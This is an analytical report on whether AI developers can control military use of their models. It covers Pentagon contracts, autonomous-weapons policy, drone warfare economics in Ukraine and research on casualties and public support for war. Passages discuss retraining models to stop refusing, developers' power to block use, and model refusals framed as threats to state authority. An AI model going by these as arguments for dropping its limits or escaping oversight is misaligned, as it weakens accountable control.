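# Whether AI developers can keep control of military AI under arms-race and procurement pressure

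## The developers, the buyers and the question of control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to read satellite images, sort intercepted messages, plan operations and steer drones. Until recently most of these programs did a single job, and defence contractors or government laboratories built them. In the 2020s a handful of companies began to offer general-purpose models, which learn from large amounts of text and images and can summarise, plan, write code or answer questions on almost any subject. Four American companies won contracts with the US Department of Defense in 2025: Anthropic (whose model is Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). The department, or Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

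A developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model, usually sets a usage policy, which is a set of written rules on what customers may do with the model. An ordinary customer who breaks the rules can lose the account. A defence ministry, however, has secret networks, legal powers over its suppliers, and foreign rivals who are also arming. A developer may therefore be unable to see or stop military uses of its model that it disapproves of. An open dispute began in the United States in early 2026 over whether developers do lack this control, and how much arms races and military purchasing worsen the problem.

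### From the developer to the user

Soldiers and analysts can get a model through companies other than its developer. Claude reached the Pentagon through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) traces this route to late 2024, when Anthropic partnered with Palantir to bring Claude to US intelligence and defence operations on Amazon's cloud. Amazon later promoted Anthropic's models for secure government work, and planned to include the cloud region it runs for top-secret data.

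Anthropic trains Claude, Amazon supplies the secure computers it runs on, and Palantir, the integrator, connects it to the military's own data and software. Suppose an analyst wants to know which vehicles left a certain base last week. The analyst types the question into Palantir's program, which gathers the relevant records and sends them to the model with the question. The answer appears on the same screen. The analyst never has to deal with Anthropic, and may not care much which developer's model read the records.

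In DefenseScoop's 2025 article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an Anthropic official said that the company does not share its model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that handing over the weights would be "a big deal", because the government could then do much more than query the model. It could, for example, retrain the model to stop declining certain requests.

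### What the Pentagon bought in July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little step-by-step instruction.

A ceiling is the most that the government may spend under a contract, so the combined $800 million is a limit, not a payment. DefenseScoop described the awards as indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which the Pentagon orders services as it needs them and pays for what it has ordered. An official would not tell the outlet whether the office had ordered anything yet. The awards therefore show how much business the Pentagon was prepared to do with each developer, but they give very little indication of how much money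 any of them received.

The same official called the work a "prototyping effort". In a prototype agreement, the military pays a company to build and test an early version, then decides whether to make a larger purchase. The CDAO's announcement did not specify a contract type, so it is unclear how this description fits with DefenseScoop's. Under either description, the military commits itself to little and can try four models side by side and order from whichever developer suits it. Each developer is assured of a small income and could earn a large one.

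Buying this way also puts use ahead of testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon took over these four contracts. The official said the department would assess risks during prototyping. That is reasonable for an experiment, but less reassuring if staff start to rely on the prototypes for real work, which was also Shanahan's worry.

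According to the CDAO, combatant commands and headquarters staff could already use many commercial models without the awards, through an Army system powered by the company Ask Sage. Others could use models inside existing data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting. A developer's model can therefore reach a targeting staff through an integrator's product, regardless of what happens to the developer's own award.

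The two sides can still amend a contract after signing it, and a buyer that wants new terms can make further orders depend on them. The Pentagon sought new terms within months, adopting a policy in early 2026 that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected the contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, and that the Pentagon then took coercive action against the company.

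### Office work, decision support and autonomous weapons

Much of what a military does with a model is office work, such as drafting messages, writing code and resolving IT tickets. Few people object to this, but Khlaaf cautions that administrative output can feed into operational decisions, with small errors accumulating along the way.

Decision support is software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person makes the final decision. Most of the known military use of Claude that matters to the dispute is decision support. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites Anthropic's list of uses, which includes intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the summer of 2026, adds that models such as Claude and ChatGPT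 can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the war in Iran.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude or any other leading general-purpose model in such a weapon.

The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is unclear. Suppose a model takes in drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images and produces a list of forty buildings in order of priority. An officer looks at each entry for a few seconds and clicks to approve it, and a missile then strikes the building. It is unclear whether a person chose those targets.

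The case is hypothetical, but its pace is not absurd. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long any officer spent on a target, since many officers can work at once and planners may have prepared targets weeks ahead. But the pace may help explain why people worry about the officer in the example.

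### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest version with confirmed wording, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. Its central standard requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of targets per officer.

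This requirement is looser than many people suppose. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The rule does not require a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who picks each target. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. Yet in 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be true in practice, but the directive does not require it.

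The directive adds mostly procedural requirements to the standard. Weapons must go through realistic testing, and operators must have clear ways to switch functions on and off. Three senior officials must also approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review required by the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons. The department defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that should engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out and put selected ones in order, provided that the operator keeps the decision to select. On this reading, an officer's click to select a target is enough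 to exempt the weapon from review. Ranking software that is separate from any weapon may fall outside the directive entirely, because the directive covers only weapon systems.

The other side's best argument comes from the same glossary, which defines "target selection" as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. By that definition, the model selected the targets, and an officer with a few seconds per building only approved them.

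CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should count as an autonomous weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands munitions from a distance. Even this wider definition would not cover the case of the forty buildings, since a person must still click before the missile is fired. Without that click, though, the same model with the same list would count as an autonomous weapon.

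The time an officer spends approving a target is a poor measure of judgment. An officer may need only a moment for a target that colleagues have checked for days, and a slow approval can involve as little thought as a fast one. Wei and Shu propose a better test, whether authorised staff can contest the model's output by rejecting it, tracing the data behind it and sending doubtful cases higher up. Early in the Iran war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. An officer looking at the same record would have had little chance of catching the error, however long they spent on it.

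The 2023 wording may not last. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum, and that the Pentagon had already announced an update before the memorandum was signed.

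### Two meanings of keeping control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that most of the AI safety literature uses "control" to mean people constraining an AI system, often without defining the word. They argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it.

A commander keeps control of a military AI system if it does what its operators order and stops when they tell it to. A developer keeps control if it can know how those operators use its model, refuse or limit a use, change the model, or withdraw it. These two kinds of control can conflict. If a commander orders something the developer has forbidden, a model that always obeys its operators will do it, and a model that declines will be working as its developer intended but will seem defective to the commander.

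The White House memorandum requires that military AI be steerable and controllable. It also requires that no company be able to block or disable a system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government wants commanders to control these systems and developers to have as little control as possible. Wei and Shu give a rationale for limiting developers' control. They count built-in refusals, unrequested updates and the power to withdraw service, all of which a developer might call safeguards, as threats to a state's authority over its own decisions.

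The argument below is about whether the developer can keep control of its AI. Misuse here can mean either a use that breaks the law or a lawful use that the developer's stated limits forbid. The difference matters because a government could keep a promise to obey the law and still use the AI in ways the developer forbids.

### The argument in steps

1. Armed forces have reasons to prefer replaceable machines, meaning uncrewed systems cheap enough that their owner accepts losing them. A lost machine costs money, where a lost crew costs lives and public support.
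2. Firms have reasons to sell such machines, since a war uses them up and the buyer must come back for more.
3. Large numbers of machines need software to find targets and coordinate attacks. CSIS puts the team behind a single Ukrainian or Russian strike drone at three to six people, which no army can afford for each of many thousands. This draws AI developers into the supply chain.
4. Once a model is inside military systems, its developer may be unable to see how the military uses it, or to limit, change or withdraw it.
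5. A developer that means well may therefore be unable to stop misuse.
6. Arms races make this worse. A state that fears falling behind presses its suppliers to drop their limits, and a developer that fears losing ground to less careful competitors has a reason to give way.
7. Military purchasing makes it worse again. A buyer with several suppliers can replace one that refuses, and can write contracts that leave the developer no say.
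8. The good intentions of developers are therefore a weak safeguard against military misuse, and weakest when competition between states is most intense.

None of this settles whether developers should have such power. Someone who thinks only elected governments should set the limits can accept all eight steps and welcome the eighth.

Some of the steps could also hold even if others failed. Steps 4 and 5 could hold even if armies had no interest in cheap drones, because a government can misuse a model for surveillance without using drones. If step 4 proved false, the argument would depend on steps 6 and 7, because a developer that could stop a use might still let it continue for fear of losing the customer.

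## Why armed forces may prefer machines they can afford to lose

The military case for replaceable machines starts with the shortage of soldiers, who need months of training and are hard to replace. Factories can produce machines faster than an army can recruit, provided they can get the parts. Radio jamming cuts the link between a machine and its operator, so an army has reason to want machines that can finish an attack on their own. An army that accepts these premises will buy cheap machines in large numbers and give them increasing autonomy. The war in Ukraine has tested each premise, and the evidence supports some more than others.

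### Replaceable, reusable and single-use

Whether a machine is replaceable depends on what its loss would mean to its owner. A rough test is whether a commander would send it on a mission from which it will probably not return. The machine's design determines whether it is reusable or single-use, meaning that it destroys itself in the attack. An air-defence missile is single-use, but a commander with few left can't treat it as replaceable. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators warned that the operations of 2026 had shown how limited American munitions stocks are.

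A first-person-view (FPV) drone is clearly a machine that armed forces can afford to lose. It is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera, and the attack version carries its explosive into the target. The Pentagon budgeted $5,000 per drone for its first large order. The terms for such machines are used loosely. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* calls these drones "expendable", while IDGA's *Drone Dominance Program Explained*, from a company that runs defence conferences, calls them "attritable", and either word fits.

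Ground robots can be reusable or single-use. Ukrainian crews drive some of them to the front with rations and bring them back with wounded soldiers. Others, such as the four-wheeled "Hyena", carry explosives to an enemy dugout and blow up there. Both kinds are replaceable, but a commander will be less willing to risk a robot with a casualty on board than an empty one.

An uncrewed combat aircraft that does some of a fighter jet's work is harder to classify as expendable. Suppose one costs $30 million. The bill summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $704 million for five extra F-35A fighters, or about $141 million each. Because the uncrewed aircraft would cost about a fifth as much and carry no pilot, an air force might send it against strong air defences in a major war. But $30 million would also buy 6,000 FPV drones, and if an air force had only fifty of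 the uncrewed aircraft, each loss would matter. The aircraft is therefore expendable only in comparison with an F-35, and only when the target is valuable enough to justify the risk.

### Soldiers, factories and parts

Ukraine has reason to want machines because it is fighting a larger army. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold because Ukraine is short of soldiers. Reuters visited the Third Army Corps, one of Ukraine's better-regarded formations, for *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, which The Jerusalem Post published in September 2026. The corps wants ground robots to replace around a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year, an ambition that comes from a commander who is enthusiastic about the technology.

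The United States is under less pressure of this kind, but the Senate committee's bill for 2027 includes $202.9 billion for pay and benefits, nearly a fifth of the total. Drones will reduce that sum only if the armed forces employ fewer people, and drone units need people too.

Machines are quicker to produce than soldiers in Ukraine and Russia. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) puts their output at many millions of FPV drones a year. More spending cannot increase the number of twenty-year-olds a country has this year, so an army that needs more firepower quickly will first try to build more machines.

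Both countries, however, rely on cheap Chinese components, which American law bars the Pentagon from using. The Pentagon wanted its first eleven suppliers to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin found that after more than five months they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and only three companies had finished. The likely cause was a shortage of approved motors, batteries, chips and sensors. Even so, that is a lot of weapons for a new industry. An army can replace machines quickly if it controls the supply of parts, or if the country that controls it will keep selling.

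### The cost of destroying one target

Cheap weapons often miss, so an army often needs more than one drone to destroy a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, destroying a target takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The average cost per target destroyed is therefore the unit price divided by *p*.

The chance of success is the hardest figure to find. *August in Ukraine* (Burke, 2026), an account of a study trip to Kyiv and Lviv, cites frontline operators who say that many drones never reach the target or fail to explode, but this is too vague to give a rate. The table below uses the Pentagon's drone prices. Every other figure in it is an assumption, chosen to be plausible and easy to divide.

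| Weapon | Unit price | Chance of success | Cost per target destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPV drone, first US order | $5,000 | 20% (assumed) | $25,000 |
| FPV drone, later US target price | $3,000 | 20% (assumed) | $15,000 |
| Guided missile | $200,000 (assumed) | 80% (assumed) | $250,000 |
| Unguided artillery shell | $4,000 (assumed) | 2% (assumed) | $200,000 |

On these figures, the $5,000 drone costs a tenth as much per hit as the missile, even though it misses four times out of five. It would remain cheaper per hit as long as its success rate stayed above 2%.

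Armour makes drone attacks much more expensive. Experts told Burke that a modern tank can take between ten and twenty FPV hits before it is out of action, and one reportedly survived more than fifty attacks. If a tank needs ten to twenty hits and one drone in five hits, the attacker needs 50 to 100 drones, which cost $250,000 to $500,000, or one to two times the price of the missile. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, claimed in 2024 that a $5,000 drone can destroy a $5 million tank, a ratio of a thousand to one. If it takes 50 to 100 drones, the ratio falls to between twenty and ten to one, which still favours the attacker but does not show that tanks are useless.

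The calculation also leaves out the crew's time. If a team of four can launch ten drones a day, a lightly protected target takes the team half a day on average, and the tank takes five to ten days. An army short of people may care more about the crew's time than about the money.

Drones are also improving, though it is hard to tell by how much. The Pentagon tests candidates in competitions it calls Gauntlets. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, quotes officials who said that only 24% of drones reached 10 km in the first Gauntlet, whereas all eleven models tested at long distance in the second reached 15 km. These results are not directly comparable, because the first counts drones and the second counts models, and neither measures whether the drones hit a target.

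### What the Pentagon plans to buy

The Drone Dominance Program is a two-year, $1.1 billion purchase of small attack drones. The first phase covered 30,000 drones for about $150 million, though the public tracker that Roblin used lists 22,320, and it is unclear why the figures differ. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced the winners of the second phase, from whom it plans to buy about 60,000 more.

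The Pentagon's plan to buy cheap drones has become less ambitious. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion, with the price falling to $2,300 each. By June 2026 the Pentagon was aiming for more than 200,000 drones at about $3,000 each. West (2026), who directs the Pentagon office that helps run the programme, told the Senate that the deadline was January 2028. Dividing the budget by the number of drones gives roughly $2,900 per drone under the first plan and up to $5,500 under the later one, although some of the money may pay for testing.

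The Pentagon has requested a much larger sum, which is in dispute. In April 2026 it asked for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, a little-known office that tests such systems with American special forces. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had in 2026.

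The Senate committee's bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. That includes an additional $3 billion for the working group and $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones. The bill provides nearly twice as much, $11.1 billion, to buy, modify and maintain the F-35.

The senators may doubt drones less than the gap between $75 billion and $6.2 billion suggests. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion of its overall budget as one-off money, through a procedure that lets the Senate majority pass spending without the other party's votes. The committee objects to paying for lasting needs this way, and lists drones among the priorities that require steady annual funding. Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'* that Senate appropriators doubted another such bill would pass.

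In that case, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones and autonomous systems, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported. A department can easily ask for more of everything, so the offer to give up other weapons is better evidence of the Pentagon's preferences than the size of its request. It suggests that the department's leaders want the cheap machines, although the offer is also a way to put pressure on Congress.

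### Jamming and the drone without an antenna

An FPV drone normally sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands the same way. A jammer blocks these signals with radio noise. If the drone carries a small computer that can recognise the target, it can fly the last stretch of the attack without the pilot.

Such a computer costs a few hundred dollars. Adding a $500 computer to the $5,000 drone in the table raises the price by a tenth, so it pays for itself if the chance of success rises from 20% to 22%. If the chance doubled to 40%, the cost per target would fall from $25,000 to $13,750. Another way to avoid jamming, which both armies also use, is to fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, but the cable limits how far the drone can go and every flight still needs a pilot.

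Until recently, Russia and Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only for the end of an attack, after a person had chosen the target. On August 24, 2026, the New York Times reported that a Russian drone had gone further. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives a detailed summary. On July 6, Russian drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The drone that killed them flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Investigators who examined the wreckage of that drone and others like it found cameras but no antennas, so no operator could have steered them. They also found small Nvidia computers, pictures of terrain for navigation, and code that, according to Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of target the drones had been trained to attack.

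The investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone then selected its final target, for example a propane tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused with no human in the loop.

The physical evidence for this is good, but most of the interpretation comes from officials on one side of the war. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The label is also open to dispute. If a person chose the petrol station and the drone chose only the tank, a lawyer could argue that the drone fits the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. That argument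 would be weak if the drone would have attacked any tank it recognised, whoever was standing beside it.

Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and a former Ukrainian defence minister said that Ukraine is testing its own in occupied Crimea. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones has not arrived yet but is plausible within a few years. McAuliffe worries that the incentive to use them will override human decisions about proportionate force and civilians.

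The Zaporizhzhia drone weakens part of the wider argument, because it shows that an army can build autonomous drones without Anthropic, OpenAI or any similar developer. A cheap onboard computer cannot run a leading general-purpose model, and the drone apparently needed only software that could match terrain and recognise a few kinds of object. AI companies are more likely to matter in choosing targets and coordinating large numbers of machines than in steering a single one. Nvidia, which makes the drone's computer, also had little control over who bought it. Ruberry notes that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers there can get it through resellers.

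### Drones and ground robots at the front

A Ukrainian defence source told Burke that drones inflict 97.8% of Russian battlefield casualties. Ukrainian forces explained to Burke how they confirm deaths and injuries, but the figure comes from a single source on one side of the war. Drones also film their attacks, which probably makes their victims easier to count than those of shells and would inflate the drones' share.

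Other weapons could still be important even if the estimate of drones' share of casualties were accurate. Darkness, bad weather and jamming limit FPV flights, while a Ukrainian officer told Burke that "artillery works all the time". Shelling can also keep soldiers in their shelters or force them out where a drone can find them, and casualty figures don't measure these effects.

Ground robot missions are a more direct measure of how much of soldiers' work machines are doing. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives monthly totals from the Ukrainian army's combat software. Robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January and 25,143 in August, and about 112,000 in the year up to early September. The number of units using them rose from 117 to 230 between January and May, according to InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026).

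It is hard to estimate how many soldiers' lives these missions saved. Some replaced trips on foot that would have killed a soldier, some replaced truck deliveries, and others may never have happened without a robot. But carrying ammunition to the front under threat from drones is among the most dangerous jobs in this war, and robots now do it tens of thousands of times a month. The strongest evidence that machines are replacing soldiers comes from this supply work rather than from combat.

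There is less evidence from combat. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a squad of five Russians who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings north of Dobropillya. Remote operators killed all five with three aerial drones and two ground robots, with no Ukrainian troops nearby. Noone adds that the use of ground robots to hold and retake positions has accelerated in the past six months.

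A larger attempt failed in the autumn of 2026, when Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines without soldiers and Russian drones stopped them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, argues that the defeat won't matter much, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack may succeed. Few people would say the same about a failed attack by 28 infantrymen. A commander can repeat a failed robot attack, and learn something each time, as long as factories can replace the losses. Still, killing five isolated men is much easier than breaking a defended line, which the robots have not yet done.

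### The people who are still needed

Reuters found that ground robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a trench or a building the way infantry can. Analysts and senior officers on the eastern front told Burke that drones still play a supporting role, and that ground troops and armoured vehicles remain the backbone of the force. But the commander of the Third Army Corps told Reuters that infantry now performs just 10% of the tasks it did before the constant threat from the air. Both views can be true if that 10% includes the tasks that decide who holds a village.

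Robots also need mechanics, drivers and people to load them. The Third Army Corps has workshops near the front for this, and a command centre where operators steer the machines with hand-held controllers. A single strike drone has three to six people behind it, so an army that switches to drones may need about as many people as before. But more of them can work in safer places than a trench, such as a workshop some distance from the front. Machines therefore reduce the number of soldiers in the most exposed positions far more reliably than they reduce the total. To reduce the total, one operator would have to run many machines at once, which requires more autonomy. This gives an army a motive for autonomy even where nobody is jamming the radio.

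Defences are improving as well. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, listed more than twenty developments in drone warfare from a single week in August, most of them concerning ways to stop drones. In the earlier calculation, a defence that cut the drone's chance of success from 20% to 5% would raise the cost per target from $25,000 to $100,000, which is still less than the cost of the missile. An army facing such a defence is likely to send more drones. President Zelensky wants Ukraine to increase its long-range drone strikes from just over 300 a day to 1,000. Better defences may thus increase demand for cheap machines, at least until those machines cost more per target than the alternatives.

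Cheap machines may also add to human losses instead of replacing them. Few armies would fire a $200,000 missile at a single soldier, but a $5,000 drone makes that attack affordable. Reuters describes a front so full of drones that almost any movement can be deadly. Ukraine buys ground robots largely because of that danger, so some of the lives they save are ones that other machines put at risk. The 97.8% figure is a share of casualties, not a total, so it cannot show whether drones have made the war deadlier. An army can probably protect its own soldiers if it has such machines and its enemy does not. When both sides have them, as in Ukraine, each side's machines protect some of its own soldiers and attack the other's, so total deaths could rise or fall.

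## Whether governments fight more readily when machines take the losses

When soldiers die in a war, their government has to justify the deaths to voters, including the soldiers' families, and to the opposition. A government that loses machines instead escapes most of this pressure, so it may start wars it would otherwise have avoided or continue wars it would otherwise have ended. The argument holds only if a government's own casualties restrain it, machines reduce those casualties, and no other restraint replaces them. It applies best when only one side has such machines, whereas both sides in Ukraine have them.

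### Who decides on a war and who pays for it

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of the argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate, Kant wrote, because they will have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who treats the state as private property can declare war for trivial reasons and give up no comforts. Kant's restraint works only if the people who decide on a war also suffer its consequences. Machines can weaken that link without any change to the constitution, since citizens keep their vote but fewer of them fight. Where a ruler never needed the citizens' consent, there is less of this restraint for machines to remove.

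The cost of a fleet of machines may not restrain Kant's citizens, even though they pay for it through taxes. Jonathan Caverley, a political scientist, explains why in *Democratic Militarism* (2014). Suppose the average income in a country is $60,000, the median voter earns $40,000, and everyone pays the same tax rate. If the government spends an extra $300 per taxpayer on weapons, the median voter pays only $200, because people with above-average incomes pay more than $300 each. A draft by lottery doesn't favour the median voter in this way, since it exposes rich and poor families to the same risk. When a military replaces soldiers with equipment, the median voter therefore pays less than an equal share for military power. This gives even well-informed voters a reason to accept more of it, including more war.

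The theory depends on who pays, so it would be weaker in a country that taxed the poor heavily. The United States ended its draft in 1973, so most American voters already face little risk of having to fight. Replacing volunteers with machines may therefore change their calculations less than ending the draft did.

Richard Gatling patented an early rapid-fire gun in 1862. He later recalled seeing soldiers come home from the American Civil War wounded, sick or dead, and thinking that a gun that let one man do the work of a hundred would make large armies unnecessary. Armies bought such guns but kept growing. Governments wanted more fighting power than their rivals, who could buy the guns too, so they didn't use the guns to get a fixed amount of power with fewer men, as Gatling had assumed they would.

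Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, apply the restraint argument to autonomous weapons. They argue that governments would be readier to fight even if the weapons killed no more civilians than soldiers do, an assumption the researchers consider optimistic. A strong state attacking a weak one would face less anger at home. Small clashes between equals would become easier to start, and any of them could escalate. Total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. For example, if wars became half as deadly but three times as common, total deaths would rise by half.

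### Fifteen points for every tenfold rise

The best-known evidence that casualties restrain democracies comes from the political scientist John Mueller, who compared opinion polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars in a 1973 book. Mueller matched support for each war with the total number of American casualties at the time of the poll. In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. If *S* is support in per cent, *C* is total casualties and *a* is a constant for the war, then

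*S* = *a* − 15 log₁₀ *C*.

Public support falls with the logarithm of casualties, so each early casualty reduces it more than a later one does. A government loses as much support when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000.

Suppose that planners expect a war to kill 10,000 of their soldiers, and that machines could cut this to 100. Mueller counted the wounded as well as the dead, but if deaths are a steady share of casualties, both fall by the same factor. Going from 10,000 to 100 is two tenfold steps, worth 30 points. A war that would have ended with 40% support would end with 70%. Smaller reductions bring much less:

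| Cut in losses | Gain in support |
| --- | --- |
| One third | 2.6 points |
| One half | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 15 points |
| 99% | 30 points |

An army that replaces some of its infantry with robots would therefore gain little public support. The large gains come only when machines take almost all the losses. The formula also cannot predict support for a war without casualties on one's own side, because zero has no logarithm. Mueller measured how people reacted to losses that had already happened, so applying the rule to expected losses goes beyond his evidence.

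Casualties alone may not have caused the decline. *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"* (2007), a hostile blog post that quotes the finding at length, points out that casualties mount as a war drags on, so anything else that builds up over time would produce the same curve. The Second World War killed far more Americans than Korea or Vietnam, yet in early 1944 only 14% expected to feel later that entering it had been a mistake.

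Iraq is also an imperfect fit. Mueller wrote in 2005 that support for the Iraq war had fallen much faster than support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam at the same number of casualties. The blog post takes this as a sign that Americans were judging the war by more than their own losses. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still treats mounting casualties as the most important cause of falling support. It uses the American record to predict that Russian support for the war in Ukraine will fall sharply at first and then more slowly.

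The pace of losses also affects public support for a war. Gartner and Segura, in *War, casualties, and public opinion*, reanalysed Mueller's data and found that recent casualties help explain opinion when losses are accelerating. Machines that kept losses slow and steady might therefore preserve some support even if the final toll were the same.

### Whether people care more about winning

Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver (2006) argue in *Success Matters* that Americans' tolerance for military deaths depends on whether they think a war is right and whether they think it will succeed, and that expected success matters more. Polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars offer some evidence for this. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) studied rare surveys that asked Americans about the prospect of victory, and found that these expectations affected support for the wars.

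In the correspondence *Casualties and Polls*, Louis Klarevas objected that the three had artificially split Iraq casualties into separate measures for three phases of the war. Other critics suggest that causation may run the other way, with people expecting to win a war because they already support it.

If expected success matters most, machines will raise support for a war mainly by making people expect their side to win. So far they don't seem to do this. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) found that Americans rated drones, piloted aircraft and ground troops about equally likely to achieve their objectives. However, the research on success covers wars in which Americans were dying, and people may pay less attention to a failing war when none of their own troops are being killed.

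### What the experiments found

Walsh and Schulzke tested the restraint argument directly. They gave people a mock news story about a planned US attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen. They randomly assigned each person a version in which the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or paratroopers, and each person then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. One sample was 1,000 adults representative of the United States, and another was 1,202 people recruited online.

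People who read about paratroopers were less supportive than people who read about drones. After adjustment for party, age and similar traits, their odds of giving the highest rating were 28% lower in the representative sample and 35% to 37% lower in the online one. If half of the people who read about drones had chosen the highest rating, 28% lower odds would mean that about 42% of those who read about paratroopers did. Support did not differ significantly between drones and piloted aircraft, perhaps because American pilots have been so safe in recent wars. Most people backed the attack whichever version they read.

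In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps had argued that drones create it, because a country that risks none of its own people may fight when it doesn't need to. Walsh and Schulzke asked 1,147 people about an attack to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge, and told half of them that alternatives, such as airdropping weapons to the Iraqis, were likely to work. Support for the attack was lower in that half by similar amounts whether it used drones, aircraft or ground troops, whereas people who read about drones should have ignored the alternatives if drones made them careless.

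Even the modest preference for drones may result partly from the study's design. People who read that a government has chosen drones may guess that the mission is especially dangerous for soldiers, and that guess may change how they judge it. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three new experiments in which the weather determined whether drones or ground troops were used, so the choice gave no clue about the mission. Support no longer differed between the two. Walsh also worked on the original study, which counts in this result's favour.

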